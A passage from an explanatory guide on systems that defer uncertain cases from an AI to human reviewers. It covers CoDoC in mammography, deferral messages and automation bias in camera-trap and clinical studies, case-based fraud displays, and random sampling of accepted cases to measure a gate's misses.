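The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in 2023. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes it as an add-on for an existing AI that reads medical images. It learns from three items per past case: the AI's confidence score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, established for instance by biopsy. It does not use the image itself, and a few hundred cases are usually enough to train it.

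CoDoC compares the accuracy of the AI with that of clinicians at each confidence score. Typically, the AI is more accurate only when its score is close to 0 or 1, so CoDoC accepts the AI's reading in those cases and defers to a clinician in the rest. On a large set of British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual clinical workflow without missing any additional cancers. In simulations where the AI could act alone on some cases, clinicians had to read two-thirds fewer cases.

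CoDoC's only information about a new image is the score, so it would accept a confident reading of an X-ray unlike any in the training data. A distance test would add protection against this. The results also come entirely from historical records, in which the clinicians did not know that any AI was involved. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that hospitals will have to study how clinicians behave when they work with AI. The camera-trap study, in which both had already taken part, found that people's accuracy changes with what they learn about the machine.

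*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them left radiologists with 74% to 92% fewer cases to assess.

### What should the reviewer see?

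When the system defers a request, it can tell the clerk that it has deferred, show her the decision it would have made, do both, or do neither. Bondi and colleagues tested all four options on their 198 participants, each of whom saw 20 photographs under each option. The two approximate figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Message with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
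|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral improved their accuracy, possibly because they realised that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction hurt their accuracy. A correct prediction raised it by 5.1 points compared with no message, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. The loss was larger because people and the model tended to make errors on the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so there was less room to improve. When it was wrong, people were unsure and easier to mislead. The prediction changed answers more often when people had low confidence in their own judgement.

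The machine is least reliable on the cases it defers, so its predictions are a poor thing to show people on those cases. But Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. They also gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when told that the machine had deferred, though the messages otherwise had somewhat different effects.

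A larger study with clinicians found a drawback to announcing a deferral. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each of which has its own treatment. An AI scored all three. For some clinicians, it hid the scores that were likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the scores that were likely to mislead.

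| Workflow | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI shows every score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers on misleading scores | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second row is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Deferral brought needless treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the scores still on display may have drawn attention away from the hidden one.

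The diagnostic AI deferred on one diagnosis while showing the others, but the camera-trap model deferred on the whole photograph. That may explain why the message caused omissions in the diagnostic study and helped in the camera-trap study. The equivalent at a refund desk would be a form on which the system has filled in the price and return postage but left compensation for damage blank. The clerk may take the blank to mean zero. It is safer to leave the whole form to her or to require an explicit answer in that field.

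Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was not designed to compare these groups. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which cases to defer, so about nine in ten hidden scores were wrong. A real gate would hide many more correct scores. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones.

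### Showing similar past cases

A case-based system can show the clerk its evidence instead of its conclusion. In court, a judge who receives a computer's estimate of whether a convict will reoffend usually learns only how accurate the program is on average. In *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors* (2020), Lau and Biedermann propose also showing her the most similar past cases, which she could compare with the present one much as lawyers compare precedents. They make a legal argument and report no experiment.

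*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a display built for a Dutch bank. When a model flags a transaction as fraud, the display plots the most similar past transactions as points, coloured by whether they turned out to be fraud. Points closer together are more alike.

The main test used simulated analysts. Each analyst's confidence that an alert was real fraud was the share of fraud among neighbouring transactions, with each neighbour weighted by 1 divided by its distance. Suppose the nearest transaction, at distance 0.1, was fraud, and two others, at 0.2 and 0.4, were not. The weights are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the confidence is 10/17.5, or 57%. Without the weighting, it would be 33%.

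Weerts and colleagues then checked whether this confidence ranked the alerts better than the model's own score. It mostly ranked them better on three datasets, including the bank's, but worse on the fourth. Ignoring distance gave the worst results on all four. On the bank's data and one other dataset, the formula needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model, so showing only the nearest case may not be enough.

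The choice of distance measure also mattered. Transactions of $9,990 and $10,010 look almost identical, but a model with a rule at $10,000 may score them very differently. Weerts and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between explanations, meaning how much each feature contributed to the model's score. Distance between explanations worked best on three of the four datasets.

Real analysts may not follow the formula. Four of them tried the display and rated its usefulness 5.6 out of 7 on average, but nobody measured whether it improved their decisions. Earlier work by the same researchers suggested that showing analysts the explanations alone did not help them decide better.

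When a distance gate defers a request, showing the clerk similar past cases helps most if the request is ambiguous. A clerk who sees that two colleagues decided almost identical headphone returns differently can look for the reason. The nearest past case to the burned piano is an expired cinema voucher, and showing it may only encourage her to treat the piano like a voucher. The display should at least show how far each case is from the request.

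### Automation bias and lost practice

Lau and Biedermann observe that a recommendation tool becomes a decision tool once people accept every recommendation. A clerk who approves whatever the system suggests adds delay and expense but no protection.

Following the machine is often sensible, however. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions together with AI partners. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from what both AIs had proposed. The teams were right 81.7% of the time, compared with just over a third for people alone and about three-quarters for the better AI answer on each question. Relying on the AIs helped these teams because the AIs were much better at the quiz than the people were. A gate reverses that situation because it selects the cases in which the machine is weak.

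One remedy is to have people decide before they see the system's answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, junior specialists made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy improved, and the suggestions were particularly valuable for rare diseases. So the clerk can still benefit from the system's opinion on an odd request if she records her own first. The shop can also keep both answers and learn whether the clerk or the system is usually right.

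A system could also choose between the AI's answer and the person's automatically. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested a rule that used the AI's answer when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than its second choice, and the person's answer otherwise. On one task, the rule was more accurate than participants were with any form of advice they received. But it reused answers from people who had already seen the AI's probabilities, so the result is only a reference point.

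A gate may gradually make people worse at judging the cases it sends them. If the system handles every ordinary kettle complaint, new clerks will never learn what one looks like, which makes it harder to see what is odd about a strange one. Their error rate h could then rise even as the gate improves. This is a plausible worry more than a measured effect. The camera-trap and respiratory-failure experiments each took about half an hour or less per person, far too short for anyone to lose a skill. A shop can guard against the problem by mixing ordinary requests into the clerks' work without marking them as ordinary.

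The shop can check h by giving some deferred requests to two clerks separately. If each clerk is wrong with probability h and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on a yes-or-no decision with probability 2h(1 − h). A disagreement rate of 18% implies h is about 10%. The true value of h is higher if clerks tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why accepted cases need review too

In the workload example, the clerks see 180 new requests but not the 20 that passed the gate. If the shop reviews only deferred requests, its records will show plenty of correctly deferred cases but none that the gate wrongly let through, however many of those there are. Fraud alerts have the same problem, because a bank's analysts normally investigate only the transactions that a model flags. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system also has to learn from feedback that arrives late and only for the cases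 it deferred.

The remedy is to send the clerks a random sample of accepted requests. Of the 9,330 requests the system accepts each day, 20 are of a new kind that it missed. If clerks review 50 accepted requests a day, which takes most of one person's day, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Over 30 days, the chance of finding at least one missed request rises to 96%.

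The shop also needs the sample to estimate what share of new requests the gate catches. Suppose clerks find 3 new requests among the 1,500 they review in those 30 days. At that rate, all 279,900 accepted requests would include about 560 new ones that the gate missed. The gate correctly deferred 5,400 new requests in that time, so it caught about 5,400/5,960, or 91%. With only three misses in the sample, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 77% to 98%.

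In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade some of the AI's answers, and the method uses these grades to automate as much work as it can while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit. The paper also derives a minimum amount of human effort that any such method needs, so a better test for when to defer can't eliminate human checking.

Even if clerks decide the sampled requests without seeing the system's answers, their errors will cause many of the disagreements. If the system gets 0.5% of accepted requests wrong and clerks get 1% wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 5 mistakes by the system and 10 by the clerks. Treating every disagreement as the system's error would triple its apparent error rate, and adding the clerks' answers to the case base would replace good precedents with bad ones. A second clerk, who doesn't know which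 answer came from whom, should settle each disagreement before it is counted or any answer is added.
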